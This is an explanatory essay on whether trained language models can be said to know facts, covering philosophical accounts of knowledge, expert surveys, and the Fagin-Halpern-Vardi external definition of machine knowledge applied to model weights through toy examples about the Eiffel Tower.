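# Whether trained models know facts, and what evidence supports saying so

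## The question and the ideas it needs

Users often say that a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT, knows French, knows the rules of chess, or knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any such claim is literally true and what evidence would settle the matter. They disagree partly about what "know" means and partly about what happens inside the model. These questions are hard to separate because, as Millière and Buckner observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), people's unstated assumptions determine which evidence they count.

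Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) write in *Defining Knowledge* that claims about what language models know are abundant in the research literature on these models. Journalists make such claims less often. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026) reports that, in more than 20 billion words of news, writers paired ChatGPT with "knows" more often than with any other mental verb, but only 32 times.

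The claim that a model knows the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could mean any of three things. It could mean only that the model's state contains the information, as a guidebook does. It could mean that the model answers correctly when asked. Or it could mean that something inside the model works the way a known fact works in a person. A person uses the same piece of knowledge to buy a ticket to Paris to see the tower, correct a friend who places it in Rome, and conclude that it is in France.

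One of these claims can be true when another is false. A guidebook contains the information but does not answer questions, so showing that a system contains information does not show that it will answer correctly. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each input in a gigantic table of possible exchanges. It would answer "Paris" every time, but few people would want to say that it believed anything, so a correct answer does not establish the claim about inner workings.

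### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers, which then passes through the layers. At each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from other tokens into a token's list, so the numbers for "Tower" come to depend on the "Eiffel" before it. The temporary numbers the network computes are called its activations.

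At the end the network yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

If "Paris" has the highest probability, the program will usually print "Paris", append it to the text, and run the computation again for the next token.

Training sets the model's weights. An optimisation procedure takes a passage of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a penalty. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. For example, if the right token is "Paris", a model that gives it a probability of 0.02 incurs a penalty of about 3.9, and one that gives it 0.9 incurs about 0.1. Developers repeat this over what is often trillions of words. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but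 bad at following instructions. Developers then turn it into a chatbot through further training, called posttraining. They train it first on example prompts with suitable responses, then on human rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

Whatever information a model has about the Eiffel Tower's location results from many small adjustments made during training. It is difficult to tell what the model knows because nobody enters a record that reads "Eiffel Tower: Paris", which one could look up in a database.

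Finding out whether a trained model knows anything requires studying the model itself, because its training objective doesn't settle the question. Some argue that a model learned to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all it does, and so it knows nothing. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument overlooks posttraining, which optimises for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Rejecting the argument doesn't show that models know anything.

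### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model can also take a fact from its prompt, the text supplied to it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues on a network trained on sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". The researchers trained small classifiers to read from the network's activations whether the chest contained the key. A fact like that is available to the model only while the prompt is present, whereas the same weights will yield "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower again in a new conversation.

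This difference affects what counts as evidence. Suppose a user pastes in a travel article about the Eiffel Tower and then asks where the tower is. The answer "Paris" is no evidence that the weights store the fact, because a model without it could copy the answer from the article. A prompt can also hide a stored fact. Given a story in which engineers have moved the tower to Rome, a model may well answer "Rome" for as long as the story lasts, but this wouldn't show that the stored fact was gone.

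Philosophers have an older distinction that nearly matches this one. Belief, desire and hope are propositional attitudes, which means they are attitudes to a proposition, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Chalmers divides these attitudes into dispositional ones, which are typically inactive but can become active, and occurrent ones, which are active at a given time. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, since he holds it even when he is asleep. When he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, the judgment is occurrent. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. On this scheme, the weights encode the location of the Eiffel Tower as something like a standing belief, which becomes something like a judgment when a question about the tower produces the relevant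 activations.

Chalmers offers this as a rough division. It works well enough for the Eiffel Tower, but other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a long prompt mentions a key once, at the top. While the model writes three pages about something else, the activations from that early sentence remain available, but the model may not use them. They ought to count as occurrent because they are activations, yet they behave rather like a belief that someone holds without thinking about it.

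Beliefs are usually understood as mental states, so claiming that a model believes something raises the dispute over whether machines have minds. Chalmers proposes to avoid this dispute with "generalized" propositional attitudes, which keep the explanatory role of belief or desire without assuming a mind. His simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70.

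### What philosophers mean by knowledge

Knowing that something is so differs from knowing how to do something. Philosophers call the first propositional knowledge, and knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is an example. A cyclist knows how to ride but may be unable to state a single truth about balance. Language models do many things that look more like know-how. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although "cabinet" is the nearer noun. Many experiments suggest that modern models are sensitive to this kind of grammatical structure, but this skill doesn't imply that a model knows any proposition about verbs.

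Propositional knowledge is factive: what someone knows is true. Writing $Kp$ for "the model knows that $p$", logicians put this as axiom T:

$$Kp \rightarrow p$$

The axiom implies that inspecting a model can never establish by itself that the model knows something, because somebody has to check the world as well. Suppose that engineers dismantled the Eiffel Tower overnight and rebuilt it in Lyon. In the morning the model's weights would be unchanged, but the model would no longer know that the tower is in Paris, because the tower wouldn't be there.

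On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief, so truth alone is not enough. *Justified True Belief revisited*, by Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, gives an example of each condition failing. Someone who correctly guesses that a die has landed on 3 doesn't know it, because the guess isn't justified. A researcher with extensive evidence that a medication works doesn't know that it works if she doesn't believe it. And a person who believes on good evidence that a treatment works doesn't know that it works if it in fact fails.

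In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, because it can be true by luck. In one case that Fischer and colleagues retell, Peter leaves his watch on the table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the watch and puts an identical one in its place. Peter afterwards believes that there is a watch on the table. His belief is true, and he has excellent grounds for it, having put a watch there himself. But it is true only because the burglar left a replacement, and many philosophers deny that Peter knows it.

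Each condition is hard to apply to a machine. One account of justification that could at least apply to a network is reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if a process that mostly yields truths produced it. Belief is more contentious. Among the positions that Millière and Buckner survey, the most dismissive treats talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, and a milder one treats it as a useful fiction. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models have inner states that represent things, but find it debatable whether these states are beliefs, partly because a model's output can change with the wording of the prompt. At the other end, Cappelen and Dever argue that we already say, and mean literally, that a model answered a question, and that answering presupposes beliefs. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, writing about computer systems, offer a definition of knowledge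 that avoids this dispute because it requires neither belief nor justification. Under their definition, a machine knows whatever its state guarantees.

These are philosophers' requirements, and ordinary speakers seem to have different ones. Fischer and colleagues had 1,295 people in the United States judge whether a man called Steve "knows" a claim about climate change or about an astrophysical phenomenon named Galactic Pulse. They independently varied Steve's confidence, his justification and the truth of the claim, and told participants outright when the claim was false. Confidence mattered most, shifting judgments by about 42 percentage points, against 18 for truth and at most 5 for justification. More than half of participants credited Steve with knowledge of a false claim when he was confident, but only about a quarter credited him with knowledge of a true claim when he was unsure despite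 strong justification.

The experiment was about a human being, so it doesn't show how people judge machines. If the pattern carries over, though, people will say that a confident-sounding model "knows" things whether or not its answers are true. That is a reason to put little weight on how natural it sounds to say that a model knows something.

### What the experts answer

Fierro and colleagues compared how language processing researchers conceive of knowledge with the standard definitions in philosophy, and found inconsistencies and gaps. They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions of knowledge they prefer and whether they think language models can really be said to know.

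A sample of 100 is small for comparing philosophers with computer scientists. If half the respondents came from each group, a share near 50% in either one would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only a wide gap between the groups would mean much. The paper appeared in October 2024, so the answers concern models from that year or earlier, and the systems have changed a great deal since.

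The closest later survey is about intelligence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 complete responses, mostly from academics, gathered between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% of respondents regarded current systems as intelligent. The item closest to knowledge was "knowledge acquisition", which 79% included in intelligence and 44% said current systems lack. But the questionnaire explained the phrase as "learning, understanding or gaining knowledge and skills", so a respondent could say that a model lacks it because its weights stay fixed after training, and still agree that the model knows where the Eiffel Tower is.

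Respondents were less sceptical about future systems built on similar technology. Asking about future systems is useful because people can say no about present models for different reasons. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires a mind, and that no program could have one, will also say no about every future model, but someone who only finds present models too erratic may say yes about a later one.

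The debate was still unresolved in September 2026, when *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) set out two opposed views. Yildirim and Paul say that models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions, but lack the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have. Goddu and colleagues consider it "misguided and downright dangerous" to credit models with even a part of human-like knowledge, because this misleads people about the technology's limits. The two camps disagree less about the models themselves than this language suggests. Neither thinks that a model understands the Eiffel Tower as a visitor to Paris does, and they disagree about whether the more limited capacity that a model does have should be called knowledge.

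## Knowledge defined from outside the machine

Engineers said that machines "know" things long before there were chatbots, and in the 1980s computer scientists gave this usage a precise meaning. They were studying distributed systems, groups of computers that cooperate by sending one another messages. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), give a typical example of how engineers reason about such systems. A computer sends a packet of data and waits for an acknowledgment. When the acknowledgment arrives, the sender knows that the packet got through, so it can safely discard its copy and send the next one. Engineers found this reasoning natural but traditionally left the word "know" out of their formal proofs. Halpern and Moses thought the resulting proofs were unintuitive and hard to follow.

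To use the word "know" in a proof, an engineer needs a definition that applies to a computer. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986; longer version in the *Journal of the ACM*, 1992) gives one. A component of a system knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the whole system in which the component's own state is the same. The sender in the example is in the state "acknowledgment received" only when the packet has arrived, so in that state it knows that the packet has arrived, even if it has no way of reporting it.

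### Stored symbols and carried information

Fagin and colleagues describe two ways AI researchers had ascribed knowledge to machines. Researchers who take the "interpreted-symbolic-structures" approach look at what a machine stores in memory. For them, a travel program knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it stores a formula such as in(EiffelTower, Paris), which a programmer reads as a statement about the world. Some would also say the program knows this if it could derive the formula from others it stores.

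Stanley Rosenschein and his collaborators took a different approach, known as "situated automata". *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines knowledge as a correlation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. On this view, a machine can know a fact without storing any formula. Fagin and colleagues adopt this approach. It is easier to try on a language model, since nobody can look up a formula about the Eiffel Tower in a model's weights.

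### States, runs and the definition

Suppose that a system has $n$ components, which Fagin and colleagues call processes. At any moment each process $i$ is in some local state $\ell_i$. The environment is in a state $e$, which is a complete description of whatever outside the processes is relevant. A global state lists all of these together:

$$s = (e, \ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n)$$

A run is one complete possible history of the system, with a global state for each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on. Fagin and colleagues identify the system with the set of its possible runs. In the 1986 paper they also assume that the environment stays the same throughout a run. This assumption can work even for sensors that watch a changing landscape, because they usually communicate about a reading from one particular time, and $e$ can describe the landscape at that time.

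Two global states are indistinguishable to process $i$ if $i$ has the same local state in both. The word suggests a process that tries to tell two situations apart and fails, but it means only that the local states are equal. Write $(r, m)$ for the moment $m$ in the run $r$, and $(r, m) \sim_i (r', m')$ if the global states at the two moments are indistinguishable to $i$. The definition of "process $i$ knows that $\varphi$" is then:

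$$(r, m) \models K_i\varphi \quad \text{if} \quad (r', m') \models \varphi \ \text{ for all } (r', m') \text{ such that } (r, m) \sim_i (r', m')$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the formula on its right is true at the moment on its left. A process knows a fact exactly when the fact is true at every moment, across all possible runs, at which the process has the same local state as it does now.

The same construction can describe a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard but can hear a hen clucking in it. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. Zoe knows that there is a hen, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog, because her information is the same either way.

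### What a lamp knows

A much simpler device than Zoe shows how the definition works in detail. Suppose that a sensor switches a lamp on exactly when a water tank is hot. The tank also has a valve, which may be open or shut and has no connection to the lamp. There are four possible global states:

| Tank | Valve | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| hot | open | on |
| hot | shut | on |
| cold | open | off |
| cold | shut | off |

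The lamp is on in two of the global states, and the tank is hot in both, so when the lamp is on, it knows that the tank is hot. The valve is open in one of those states and shut in the other, so the lamp doesn't know whether the valve is open. When the lamp is off, it knows that the tank is cold, but it still doesn't know whether the valve is open.

Now suppose that the plant's operators always shut the valve before they let the tank cool, so the tank can never be cold while the valve is open. This removes the third row of the table. The lamp is now off in only one global state, in which the valve is shut, so the unlit lamp knows that the valve is shut. The lit lamp still knows nothing about the valve. The unlit lamp has gained this knowledge without any change to the lamp, the sensor or the wires between them.

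An inspector who has learned the operators' rule can look at the unlit lamp and correctly conclude that the valve is shut. The lamp carries that information only for someone who knows the rule, because the lamp itself doesn't contain the rule.

Somebody therefore has to decide which global states are possible. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) leaves the choice of runs to the system's designer or analyst, who can get it wrong. If the operators only usually shut the valve, and an analyst removes the row anyway, then one day the tank will be cold with the valve open and the analyst will credit the lamp with knowing something false. So evidence that a machine has external knowledge has to include evidence about what can and can't happen around it. An engineer can often get this evidence for a lamp by inspecting the plant, but the possible states are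 much harder to specify for a trained network.

The textbook has a similar example with a machine that does store formulas. The machine is a knowledge base, a program that receives facts from an operator and answers queries about them. Its local state is the list of facts it has received. Suppose that everything on the list is true, the world doesn't change, and there is no prior information about the world or about what the operator will enter. Fagin and colleagues prove that the knowledge base then knows a proposition about the world exactly when the proposition follows logically from the list, so the symbolic and situated-automata approaches give the same answer in this case.

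A knowledge base can know something that its stored formulas don't imply if the operator follows a convention. Suppose that whenever the Eiffel Tower is closed for the day, the operator enters that fact before anything else. This morning the first entry is "The tower's lifts are working". The list doesn't imply that the tower is open, because lifts can work in a closed tower. But under the convention, the list would have started differently if the tower were closed, so the knowledge base knows that the tower is open, even though someone who looked only at the stored formulas couldn't tell.

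### The logic that follows

The definition has consequences for how knowledge behaves, some of which sound strange when applied to a lamp. They all follow because having the same local state is an equivalence relation, which sorts the global states into separate groups. In the original version of the example, one group contains the two states with the lamp on and the other contains the two with the lamp off. The lamp knows whatever is true in every state of the group that contains the actual global state.

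One consequence is that knowledge is closed under known implication:

$$(K_i\varphi \land K_i(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)) \rightarrow K_i\psi$$

If $\varphi$ and "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" are both true throughout the group, so is $\psi$. Suppose a hot tank is free of a certain bacterium in every possible state. The lit lamp knows that the tank is hot, so it also knows that the bacterium is absent.

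Every process also knows whatever is true in all the global states, since such a fact holds throughout every group. With the third row removed, the lamp always knows that the tank is hot or the valve is shut. It also knows every logical truth, however complicated. If someone adds arithmetic to the language, the lamp knows that 7,919 is prime.

The definition also implies factivity, $K_i\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. The actual global state belongs to its own group, so anything that holds throughout the group holds in the actual state. This inference is valid only if the analyst has included the actual state among the possible ones.

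Finally, there are two principles about knowledge of one's own knowledge, which logicians call positive and negative introspection:

$$K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_iK_i\varphi \qquad\qquad \neg K_i\varphi \rightarrow K_i\neg K_i\varphi$$

The lamp knows the same things in every state of a group, because what it knows depends only on which group it is in. If it knows that the tank is hot, "the lamp knows that the tank is hot" is true throughout the group, so the lamp knows that it knows. The lit lamp doesn't know that the valve is shut, and by the same reasoning it knows that it doesn't know this.

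Logicians call these principles S5. *Reasoning About Knowledge* mentions that philosophers have argued vociferously against S5 as an account of human knowledge, and particularly against negative introspection. For example, someone who is convinced that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon doesn't know that it is in Lyon, but he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. Closure is just as doubtful for people, who often fail to see what follows from what they know. Fagin and colleagues discuss a puzzle in which children have to work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. A child who isn't very bright may have all the information he needs and still be unable to answer.

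The 1986 paper answers that these objections apply to other notions of knowledge, not to the external one. This seems right. Saying that the lamp knows that it doesn't know where the valve is set means only that the lamp can be lit with the valve in either position, though it sounds as if the lamp had reflected on its limitations. The principles are acceptable because they require so little of the knower. For the same reason, a proof that a machine satisfies S5 is no evidence that it reasons or examines itself.

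### What Alice can know about Bob

S5 is true of every system of this kind. Fagin and colleagues also asked whether S5 allows patterns of knowledge that no system of a given type could reach. Their main example comes from earlier work by Fagin and Vardi. Two robots, Alice and Bob, observe their environment and then send each other honest messages about it. Alice doesn't know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows that it is, or it isn't raining and Bob doesn't know that it isn't.

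S5 allows this, but there is an argument that Alice could never get into such a position. Suppose it isn't raining. Then neither robot knows that it isn't. Bob could honestly send the message "I don't know that it is raining", and from this Alice could work out that it is dry. The robots would have discovered that it is dry just by talking to each other, although neither knew anything about it beforehand. That is impossible, so it must be raining. The same argument works in every situation in which Alice has the same information, so Alice knows that it is raining, which contradicts the example's starting assumption that she doesn't.

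Fagin and colleagues then describe situations in which a robot does get into this position. The statement is now "the communication line between us is working" instead of the one about rain. The line is working, Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line works, but Alice doesn't, because she can't tell whether her message arrived. She does know that if the line is down, Bob doesn't know it is down, since he would also hear nothing if she hadn't sent a message. This is the supposedly impossible pattern. The earlier argument fails here because it relies on a message from Bob, who can't send one over a dead line.

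The argument still fails if Bob has a separate, perfectly reliable line back to Alice. The pattern still arises, because when "Hello" arrives, Bob learns something about the line from Alice that neither robot knew before. In the rain example, by contrast, the robots could only tell each other what they had already observed.

The pattern can also arise through forgetting. Suppose Alice knows that Bob never forgets that it is raining but sometimes forgets that it is dry. It is raining, and Bob knows it. He sends her "I know whether it is raining" and then "I don't know that it is dry". As far as Alice can tell, either Bob knows that it is raining, or he knew that it was dry when he sent the first message and has since forgotten. Fagin and colleagues admit that this may seem a little contrived. But a machine generally needs unlimited memory to never forget anything, so any machine with a fixed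 number of states can forget.

The general result is that Alice's position is impossible if the processes never forget, each starts in a state that depends on its own independent observation of the environment, and the environment has no effect on how the system develops afterwards. Under these conditions, if neither Alice's state nor Bob's state rules out rain by itself, then there is a possible situation in which it is raining and both robots are in exactly those states.

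The impossibility can be proved without mentioning messages. Since Alice doesn't know that it is raining, there is a dry situation in which she is in her present state. In that situation neither robot's state rules out rain, so there is also a rainy situation with both robots in the same states. In the rainy situation, what Alice knows implies that Bob knows it is raining. But Bob can't know that, because he is in the same state as in the dry situation.

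Systems that meet the three assumptions therefore obey a principle that S5 doesn't contain. If the processes' combined information rules out some state of the environment, then at least one process's information rules it out alone. If any one of the assumptions is dropped, every pattern that S5 allows can occur, and S5 is complete again. The additional principle is trivial for a single lamp, because there is no other component's information to combine with the lamp's. It matters when several components each have part of the information, and an analyst then has to know about their memory and connections before saying what the components could know.

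### A notion for designers

Fagin and colleagues say their notion is for the person who designs or analyses a system. In the 1986 paper they write that a process "cannot answer questions based on its knowledge" in this sense. Their textbook has a weaker formulation, which doesn't assume that processes compute what they know or can answer questions about it. The weaker version is more accurate, since the knowledge base in the earlier example does answer questions, using a procedure that works out what follows from its list. The lamp has no such procedure, so a machine can have external knowledge whether or not it can answer questions.

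To show what a designer gains, the textbook describes a sender that has to transmit a single bit, 0 or 1, over a line that sometimes loses messages. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgment. When the receiver gets the bit, it starts sending acknowledgments and never stops. The receiver then knows the bit's value, and when an acknowledgment arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows it. If the sender stopped any earlier, the receiver might never get the bit. The receiver has to keep acknowledging because it can never know that an acknowledgment got through, since a long silence could also mean that the line has lost the sender's messages. The designer can derive both rules by asking what each machine knows at each point.

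### Whether wires know facts

One objection is that this definition of knowledge is too broad. If the lamp knows that the tank is hot, so does the wire leading to it, but most people would say that a wire doesn't know anything.

The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, concedes that it may seem strange to think of wires as knowing facts, but defends doing so because it is useful. Rosenschein and Kaelbling offer some support for this by treating the parts of a digital circuit as agents, starting with individual gates and delays, and analysing how information flows between them. They also introduce Rex, a programming language for building machines with provable informational properties. A designer can use this kind of analysis to ensure that an alarm sounds only when the tank is hot, without having to decide whether wires have minds.

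Fagin and colleagues add that people already use the word this way. When someone analysing a system says that process 2 doesn't know that process 3 is faulty, they often mean that process 2 could be in the same state whether or not process 3 was faulty. Halpern, in *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems* (1991), makes the same point about system designers and is willing to extend the definition to wires.

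The appeal to usage is the weaker part of the reply. People also say that a printer is refusing to cooperate, and this doesn't show that printers refuse things in any serious sense. The appeal to usefulness doesn't depend on the word "know", because an engineer could replace it everywhere with "carries the information that" and every proof would still be valid. The two points show that the definition identifies something real and worth studying, but not that a wire knows the tank is hot in the sense that a plumber does.

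Fagin and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think there is no single right model of knowledge and that different applications need different ones, and Halpern accepts that this one isn't adequate for all of them. One extension he mentions would account for how hard it is to compute what one knows. So the wire shows how little the external notion requires, but it refutes the definition only for someone who thinks "know" has a single meaning that the definition was meant to capture.

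The notion is also demanding in another way, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, knowledge in this sense requires information that rules out every possibility of error. Suppose a tourist visited the Eiffel Tower yesterday and has flown home. If the tower had collapsed an hour ago and she hadn't heard, her brain would be in the same state as it is now. If the analyst counts that collapse as a possible state of the world, the tourist doesn't know that the tower is still standing, although by the same definition the wire knows that the tank is hot. If the analyst leaves it out, she may well know. Nothing about the tourist herself determines which choice is right.

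## Applying the external definition to a trained model

Fagin and colleagues wrote about robots, sensors and processors. They didn't apply their definition to networks trained on text, so anyone applying it to a language model has to work out the steps. *A Theory of Machine Learning* (Kim and Kang, 2024) discusses a related theory in which a machine learns by passing through a sequence of states, but those states contain pieces of knowledge, not weights.

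### Training as a run

The environment $e$ is the state of the world, including where the Eiffel Tower stands. As with sensors that watch a changing landscape, $e$ can describe the world on a particular date, such as the day the developers stopped collecting text. The trained model can then know a dated fact, that the tower was in Paris on that day.

A run is a training history, from the random starting weights to the finished ones. Histories can differ in how the world is, in what people wrote about it, in which writings the developers collected, and in chance details such as the order of the passages. The local state is the finished weights. If $H$ is the set of histories that the analyst admits as possible, and $W(h)$ is the finished weights in history $h$, the definition becomes:

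$$w \text{ knows } \varphi \iff \varphi \text{ is true in every } h \in H \text{ with } W(h) = w$$

The model knows that the tower is in Paris if the tower is there in every admitted history that leads to exactly these weights.

Strictly, the definition compares all moments, not just final ones. It would therefore also count a history in which training passed through these weights on the way to others, because weights don't record when in training they occurred. Comparing only finished weights amounts to adding to the local state the information that training is over, which seems reasonable for a released model.

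Under the definition, an untrained network doesn't know whether the tower is in Paris or Lyon, which is a sensible result. Developers draw the starting weights at random, so the same weights could occur whichever city it was in. Anything the finished weights know about the tower's location must therefore have come from the training text. A network could also know where the tower is halfway through training but not at the end, because each adjustment overwrites the previous weights. Fagin and colleagues call knowledge cumulative when a process's state preserves its whole history, which weights don't do.

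Specifying $H$ is the hard part. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* sets out what an analyst has to supply besides the machine's own program: how the environment behaves, which initial states are possible, how actions change the state, and which runs are admissible. For a language model, the training code determines how the weights change, but not what people would have written if the world had been different. In the paper's poker example, the runs could cover all the possible deals and bidding sequences. The rules of poker determine what those are, but no comparable rules determine which texts people could have written about the Eiffel Tower.

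### Which histories to admit

A toy case shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that the tower can only be in Paris or Lyon, that the corpus (the whole body of training text) consistently asserts one or the other, and that the finished model gives whichever answer the corpus asserted. There are four histories, and A is the real one:

| History | Tower is in | Corpus asserts | Finished model answers |
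|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris | Paris | "Paris" |
| B | Paris | Lyon | "Lyon" |
| C | Lyon | Lyon | "Lyon" |
| D | Lyon | Paris | "Paris" |

If the analyst admits only A, the weights know that the tower is in Paris, how many rivets it has, and every other truth, because every truth holds in the only admitted history. The same goes for an untrained network or a stone, so "knows that" here means no more than "it is true that".

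If we also admit history B, the text varies while the world stays fixed. The weights still know every truth about the world. The tower is in Paris in every admitted history, so, oddly, the weights know this even in history B, where the model answers "Lyon".

If the analyst admits all four histories, A and D end with the same weights, but the tower is in Lyon in D, so the weights don't know where it is. More generally, if every corpus could have appeared in every possible world, the weights know nothing about the world beyond what is true in all those worlds. They can still know something about the corpus, such as that it contained the claim that the tower is in Paris.

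If we assume the corpus is honest, only A and C remain. In both, the answer matches the world, so the weights know that the tower is in Paris. Fagin and colleagues make a similar assumption in their story of Alice and Bob, where a robot may send a message only if it knows that the message is true. The assertions in a corpus only need to be true, whether or not their writers know it. The model then knows whatever its training text establishes, provided that the text affected the weights. If one honest web page gives the number of steps in the tower, but training would have produced the same weights had the number and the page been different, then the weights don't know the number.

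Histories B and D make up the remaining case, in which the corpus is always wrong. Under the external definition, a model that answers "Lyon" in this case knows that the tower is in Paris, because there are only two possibilities and the corpus always gives the wrong one. Most people would say that this model has the fact backwards. The definition doesn't capture this because it concerns only what the weights guarantee, not what the model answers.

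The weights that produce the answer "Paris" are the same in all these cases, and only the list of histories changes. *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* points out that you usually can't tell whether a process knows something from its local state alone. So examining a language model's weights isn't enough to tell whether it knows where the tower is, even if you have also checked the tower's location.

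Kim and Kang regard this kind of dependence as a defect. They take the theory to define knowledge as truth in all "epistemically possible worlds", and object that it gives no way to determine what is true in those worlds without already relying on the notion of knowledge. If "epistemically possible" means "possible for all the machine knows", their objection is right. But the external definition doesn't need that phrase, because we can find out whether two histories end with the same weights by comparing numbers. Their further point, that the results depend on what the designers know when they set up the space of states, still holds. This dependence isn't circular, because the analyst's knowledge of how people write is different from the model's knowledge of where the tower is. But it means that a claim about the model can be no better supported than the analyst's claims about the text.

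### How finely to divide the states

In the toy case, the finished weights differed only in the answer they produced, but real weights can differ in far more ways. For example, moving one comma in the corpus changes an adjustment made during training, which probably changes some weight very slightly.

Suppose that training on each admitted corpus produces different weights. Any given weights are then compatible with only one corpus, so under the external definition they know everything about it. They know how many commas it contains and every sentence in it, including sentences that the model could never reproduce. If the corpus is accurate, they also know every fact it mentions even once.

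The corpora can't all produce different weights if the analyst admits every conceivable corpus. Ten billion weights of 16 bits each have $2^{1.6 \times 10^{11}}$ possible settings. A corpus of ten trillion words, even with only two options for each word, could take $2^{10^{13}}$ forms, so a great many corpora must produce the same weights. But if the analyst admits only the thousand corpora that the developers might have gathered on slightly different days, each could well produce different weights.

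*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent's local state should consist of the information the agent may use in deciding how to act. A language model acts by producing output, so under this rule two sets of weights that give the same probabilities for every prompt count as one state. This may still be too fine a distinction, since a stray comma could change some probability in the ninth decimal place. An analyst can instead consider only the model's most probable answer to a question about the tower, as the toy case did.

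For a fixed list of histories, merging states in this way can remove knowledge but never add any, because a larger group of histories has more chances to contain an exception. A claim of knowledge is therefore safer if it holds under a coarse division. If the answer "Paris" guarantees by itself that the tower is in Paris, so do the full weights that produce it. The reverse doesn't hold, since the full weights may guarantee facts that the model has no way of using.

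### Three documents about the tower

Real corpora are neither wholly honest nor wholly false, so it is natural to give the histories probabilities. Suppose that before anyone writes anything, the tower is equally likely to be in Paris or in Lyon. Three people then write documents about it. Each is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the training procedure stores whatever the majority asserts. The stored answer is right if all three documents are right or exactly two are:

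$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

This is the chance that the model ends up with the right answer. The definition of knowledge starts from the finished state, so the relevant number is the probability that the tower is in Paris given that the model has stored "Paris". With even odds at the start, it comes to the same:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.972}{0.5 \times 0.972 + 0.5 \times 0.028} = 0.972$$

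The model does not meet the strict definition of external knowledge. In some admitted histories, the tower is in Lyon, two or three of the documents are wrong, and the model still stores "Paris". These histories account for only 2.8% of the cases in which it stores "Paris", but the strict definition allows none.

Now suppose one person wrote about the tower and the other two copied her. The majority is right exactly when she is, so the probability drops to 0.9. The corpus still contains three documents, and the model may be just as confident in its answer. Eleven independent documents would raise the probability to about 0.9997, but a thousand copies of one source would leave it at 0.9.

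The figure of 0.972 also depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. If the weights record whether the vote was unanimous, as a real network might by giving "Paris" a higher or lower probability, then two states give the answer "Paris". The probability that the tower is in Paris is about 0.9986 after a unanimous vote and 0.9, the same as for a single document, after a vote of two to one. The average of these, weighted by how often each kind of vote occurs, is 0.972.

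The starting odds matter too. Suppose the tower closes unexpectedly on one day in a hundred, and at least two of three equally reliable reports list it as closed on a certain Tuesday. The probability that it was closed is only about 0.26, because mistaken reports of closures on ordinary days outnumber correct reports of the rare closures. The same documents and training procedure can therefore leave a model with good information about one fact and poor information about another.

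Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, provide a logic for statements of this kind. It keeps the operator $K_i$ and adds formulas about the probabilities that process $i$ assigns. In the notation that Pacuit and Sack use in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, these have the form

$$a_1P_i(\varphi_1) + \cdots + a_nP_i(\varphi_n) \geq b$$

where the $a$'s and $b$ are rational numbers. The simplest case, $P_i(\varphi) \geq b$, is true at a moment if the moments at which $\varphi$ holds have a total probability of at least $b$, according to the distribution that $i$ has there. Sums allow comparisons, such as that Paris is more probable than Lyon by at least 0.9.

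For the model with three independent documents, let the distribution be the probabilities of the histories given the stored answer. One statement is then true and another is false:

$$K_w\big(P_w(\text{Paris}) \geq 0.97\big) \qquad\qquad \neg K_w(\text{Paris})$$

The weights contain external knowledge, in the strict sense, that the tower is at least 97% likely to be in Paris, but not that it is in Paris. The claim about likelihood qualifies because the probability is 0.972 in every history that ends with "Paris" stored. That probability is only as accurate as the figures of one half and 0.9 that the analyst put in.

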